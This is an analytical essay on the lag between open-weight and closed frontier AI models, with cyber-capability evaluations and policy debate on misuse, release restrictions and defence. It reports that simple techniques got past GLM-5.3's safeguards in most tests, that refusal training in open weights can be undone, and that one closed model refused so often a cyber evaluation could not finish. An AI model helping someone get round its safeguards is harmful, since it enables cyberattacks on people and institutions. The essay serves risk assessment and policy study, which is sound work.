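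These lags are backward-looking, meaning they show how far back one has to go to find a closed model as good as today's best open model. The claim that today's best model will run at home within a year is about the forward-looking lag, the time from now until an open model matches today's best closed one, which nobody can measure yet. Looking only at recent closed models that have already been matched would make this lag seem too short, because the models that are still ahead would be excluded. The study avoids this by assigning each gap to the date when the open model closed it.

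Training for public tests probably explains most of the difference, but several biases could exaggerate the gap on private ones:

- Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.
- Some private benchmarks weren't fully private, and the known leaks favoured closed models.
- Benchmarks often test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.
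- All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" group, which had the largest gap, were private, so the type of task may explain part of the difference.

The researchers also had to judge which missing models would have changed a result, and left most of those decisions to Claude Opus 4.7. They suspect the gap is larger in real work than on private benchmarks, though they call this speculation.

Qwen3.8 27B's result on ARC-AGI-2 fits the pattern. The benchmark consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples, and its main test set is only partly exposed to developers. Enterprise DNA, citing Epoch, lists a score of 42.4%. Closed models first reached about that level in November 2025, so the lag is roughly nine months, compared with 2.5 to 6.2 months on the Intelligence Index. One benchmark isn't conclusive, but I would trust the nine-month figure more as a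 guide to unfamiliar problems.

### Two forecasts

Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index on 6 August 2026 with a score of 63. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 a week later. If the lag stays below a year, a model that runs on home hardware will match Opus 5 by August 2027. Two forecasts from 2026 imply slower progress.

Osman forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and he called the forecast conservative. GLM-5.2 was already behind the frontier, so a further wait of 18 months would have made the total lag well over 18 months. The forecast did prove conservative, because Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the index in August 2026, more than a year before his date.

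I think that result nearly fulfils the forecast if "as capable" refers to benchmark scores, but the forecast remains open for general use. One commenter in anana_'s thread thought the result showed how flawed the index was, because the Qwen model was "nowhere close" to others with similar scores. Another ran their own programming test and preferred the Qwen model's research to a GLM model's. The near-tie also requires the highest effort setting, and a model of about 750 billion parameters very likely stores far more facts than the Qwen model.

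Saagar Pateder considered cheaper hardware in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*. In June 2026, he forecast that a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would run in 16 GB of memory, as on an ordinary laptop, by early 2029, more than two and a half years later. This forecast was only for equal benchmark scores, and he expected equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months. He also assumed that open models of any size trail the frontier by about four months.

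The laptop's smaller memory explains only part of the difference from Epoch's figure. With a one-year lag, a model matching Fable 5 would fit on a 32 GB card by about mid-2027. If the densing law held, halving the memory would add about three and a half months, and a laptop also needs some of its memory for other programs. Even so, a matching model would fit on a laptop by late 2027 or early 2028, roughly a year before Pateder's date. His forecast therefore implies that small models will catch up more slowly than they did between 2023 and 2025.

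## What a short lag means for misuse and regulation

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (December 2025) draws two conclusions from the short lag. The first is that anything frontier models can do will probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", which complicates the options for regulation. The second is that to hold a market lead, a company has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

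The policy conclusion is a forecast, and it needs several assumptions besides the measurement:

1. Between 2023 and 2025, home models reached the frontier's benchmark scores after 6 to 12 months.
2. The lag will stay about that long.
3. A model that matches a benchmark score also matches the abilities that worry regulators, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon.
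4. Developers will keep publishing the weights of such models.
5. Nobody can control what people do with a model on their own computer.

Epoch measured only the first. The second is uncertain because the lags measured in 2026 ranged from under six months to more than ten, depending on the benchmark. The other three need a different kind of evidence.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Much of that evidence comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of open and closed models in this field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test.

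The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the eight hardest normally take a specialist with over ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty, though eight tasks are few for judging performance at the highest level.

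The second kind is a simulated computer network, in which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The network that AISI describes in most detail has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. No defenders fight back in these networks, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also gives this result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

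AISI concludes from both kinds of test that the best open models trail by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

Two other groups got similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability level with that of a closed model from February 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index made up of security tests. The best open model on that index was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

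| Tester | Open model | What was tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch appears to count the lag back from October, while AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would give a lag of four to five months. Epoch's figure therefore doesn't show that the gap widened again after July.

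CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber ability, so a regulator who relied on general benchmarks would have expected that ability two months too late. The gap can also differ between cyber skills. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists GLM-5.3 at 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

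GLM-5.3 nonetheless completed three of thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for any openly available model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing each.

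### Why these figures are not the lag at home

The open models in the table are all far too large for a gaming card. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and at 4 bits its weights alone would fill 13 RTX 5090s. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. To find how long cyberattack capabilities take to get from frontier models to home hardware, someone would have to run the same tests on models with fewer than 40 billion parameters.

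The lag for home models may be longer when the task is attacking a network. Such attacks are long tasks, and home models still do badly on the hardest terminal tasks and run short of memory when a task involves a lot of text. Time is a smaller obstacle. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated network. Owners of an RTX 5090 reported speeds of about 150 tokens per second, at which writing that many tokens would take almost eight days. A real attempt would be faster, because much of the total is text that the model reads, which a card can process more quickly.

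### Will developers keep publishing weights?

GLM-5.3 is a good test of this because its developer knew about the danger. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledges in the model card that cyber ability had grown faster than it expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

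*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the strengthened safeguards are inadequate. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

Shortages of chips and data might slow open developers. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a frontier model requires. If he is right, the lag could grow, but developers would still have no reason to stop publishing what they build. Alibaba was still publishing small models in December 2026.

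Stopping new releases wouldn't keep abilities at their current level. According to the model card, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws, and all the improvement came from further training of the same base model. Other groups with enough skill and computing power could presumably improve published weights in the same way.

### What running a model at home adds

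A developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, whatever hardware people use. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently ends all of this. The developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

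Home hardware removes two further checks, which depend on other companies and on regulators:

| | Closed model | Open model, rented servers | Open model, own server | Open model, one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can monitor, ban or withdraw | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cloud company could identify or cut off the user | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| User must buy many chips, which a regulator could notice | No | No | Yes | No |

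Both checks are weak. A cloud company can only act if it knows who its customers are or what they run. A well-funded criminal group could also afford its own hardware, since thirteen RTX 5090s would have cost about $86,000 at Newegg's lowest price in November 2026, not counting the rest of the server. A home-sized version therefore gives such a group little that it didn't have when the large model came out.

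The difference is greater for individuals and small groups, who could run a capable model privately on a gaming graphics card that many people own. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privacy matters a great deal to criminals, because a model that nobody can monitor could help them with much of their work. He is writing about a model that needs a server, but his argument would apply to many more people if a home model became as capable.

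### Cheaper for everyone, better for the leaders

A short lag does not mean that the leading companies lose their lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model of training costs:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve the first and better algorithms improve the second. Together they have two effects:

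- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a given investment buys more performance over time, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

According to the paper, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for an image recognition task every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of the task about every six and a half months and cut it by a factor of about 160 over four years. The actual cost of reaching 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200.

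At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about three and a half years to train an equal model. The lags Epoch found are much shorter, partly because users of open weights only need hardware that can run a model another company has already trained. Pilz and colleagues therefore treat the publication of weights as a separate, irreversible way for abilities to spread.

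The performance effect supports Epoch's conclusion about business. A company can stay ahead only by continuing to improve its models, because the price of what it sold last year falls sharply. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The leader's advantage also shrinks once several models do a job almost perfectly, because a better one adds little and customers can choose the cheapest.

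Large developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first, so governments can learn about it by supervising a few companies. These developers may also be able to use their stronger models to build defences against misuse. But this doesn't make an attacker's model less capable, and Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that even a superior model can't provide a good defence.

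### Restricting the release of dangerous models

The case for restricting release starts from the fact that publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a dangerous model has to be stopped beforehand. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that limits on access to some abilities will become increasingly necessary as models improve. A government needn't restrict all open models to impose such limits. It could require tests before release and hold back only the models that cross a defined threshold.

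Such a rule would be meant to catch models like GLM-5.2. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Another non-profit found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, but their developers can repair these weaknesses. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that open models may carry a higher risk but that all powerful models should undergo safety tests.

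The main objection is that enforcement gets harder over time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier always requires enormous computing clusters that a government can find. A fixed level of ability may be very expensive at first, but it soon becomes cheap, so the authorities have to watch more and more people. Toner notes that chip export controls can limit who builds a giant cluster but can't stop someone from putting eight graphics cards in a basement.

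Nuclear controls had an advantage over controls on AI. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that they were enormously costly, and enforceable only because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falling until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Anyone with a large plot of land would then be under suspicion.

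Models small enough to run at home make this problem worse. A rule based on a model's size or training cost would catch GLM-5.3 but could miss a 30B model that reaches the same ability later. To catch both, a rule would have to test ability directly, and it would cover a growing number of developers. It would also have to reach companies abroad, since Chinese developers make many of the best open models. An article in Lawfare adds that licensing could harm the American AI industry, and that a review with unclear standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to improve safety reliably.

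Under a voluntary framework, the White House reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reports that the framework so far doesn't cover open models, for which review before release matters most. Chinese rules apply to the developers of many open models, but Graham Webster of Stanford University notes that these rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

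### Using the lag to prepare

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities spread without safeguards. Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer" and considers it the main alternative to permanent restrictions. The approach is a form of societal adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes as reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread to a given extent.

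Toner's examples include helping operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, building defensive software with the best available models, and planning for recovery after a major attack. To counter biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. Most of these measures don't depend on AI, and they would be useful even if the forecasts of misuse proved wrong.

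Anthropic tried a version of this in April 2026. Instead of releasing its Claude Mythos Preview model publicly, it gave the model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later but scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index, so the defenders had slightly longer before an open model fully caught up.

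The obvious objection is that a few months is too short. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and the Firefox experiment showed that an open model can help attackers in the meantime. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too brief or the necessary changes too difficult, and that new techniques could suddenly improve models that are already public. She therefore supports modest delays before release and better forecasts of new abilities. Her position is fairly close to that of people who want restrictions for a year or two, but not to that of people who want them permanently.

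The relevant estimate for planning these defences is AISI's 4 to 7 months, not Epoch's 6 to 12. Serious attackers can rent or buy a server, so the time to prepare ends when a large open model appears, even if no equivalent fits on a gaming card yet. Epoch's figure for home hardware is an estimate of when the number of possible attackers may grow much larger.

### Keeping models open for defenders

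Supporters of open release argue that defenders need these models as much as attackers do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. He argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai makes a similar case for GLM-5.3. It wants small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software to have advanced tools, not just a few closed-model companies, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026. Z.ai has also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek.

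Running models privately particularly helps defenders. A hospital or bank can examine its own systems without sending confidential data to another company or depending on a model that the developer can change or withdraw. AISI acknowledges these advantages and uses open models in some of its safety research.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The disagreement is partly about who benefits, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack and many hospitals don't. Papadatos's argument is strongest for organizations that are slow to repair their systems, while Delangue's is strongest for technically skilled defenders who would otherwise have no access to a model this good.

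### Open models in scenarios of the future

The lag also matters for detailed AI forecasts. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a few leading companies and governments race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Critics object that it leaves out open models almost entirely. In the scenario, a frontier model of February 2028 can design "mirror life", an artificial organism that could destroy much of the natural world. If open models trail by a year, anyone could have a model with that ability by February 2029, but the scenario doesn't mention this, even though it continues until 2030.

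Kokotajlo replied that the authors had limited space and had thought about the question only a little. He did not expect open models to be good enough to create such a weapon on their own before 2028, and he thought few groups would want one. After that, he thought, the leading AI systems would be powerful enough to detect most terrorists and limit the damage from the rest. He said he wasn't confident of this. He also argued that a year-old model would be irrelevant during an extremely rapid acceleration of AI progress.

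A critic replied that many AI researchers don't share this view and asked for a survey or formal argument supporting it. Kokotajlo pointed to the research published with the scenario and said he wouldn't trust a survey, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject.

They disagree less about the lag than about the speed of progress. If frontier models improved three times as fast, the four-month lag that Epoch AI found in early 2026 would amount to about 24 points on its index instead of 8. Open models would then matter much less in a contest for the lead. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would still need only a model with a fixed level of ability, and would get it sooner. Kokotajlo's reply therefore depends on the leading AI systems being able to protect everyone, and on their owners using them to do so within about a year.
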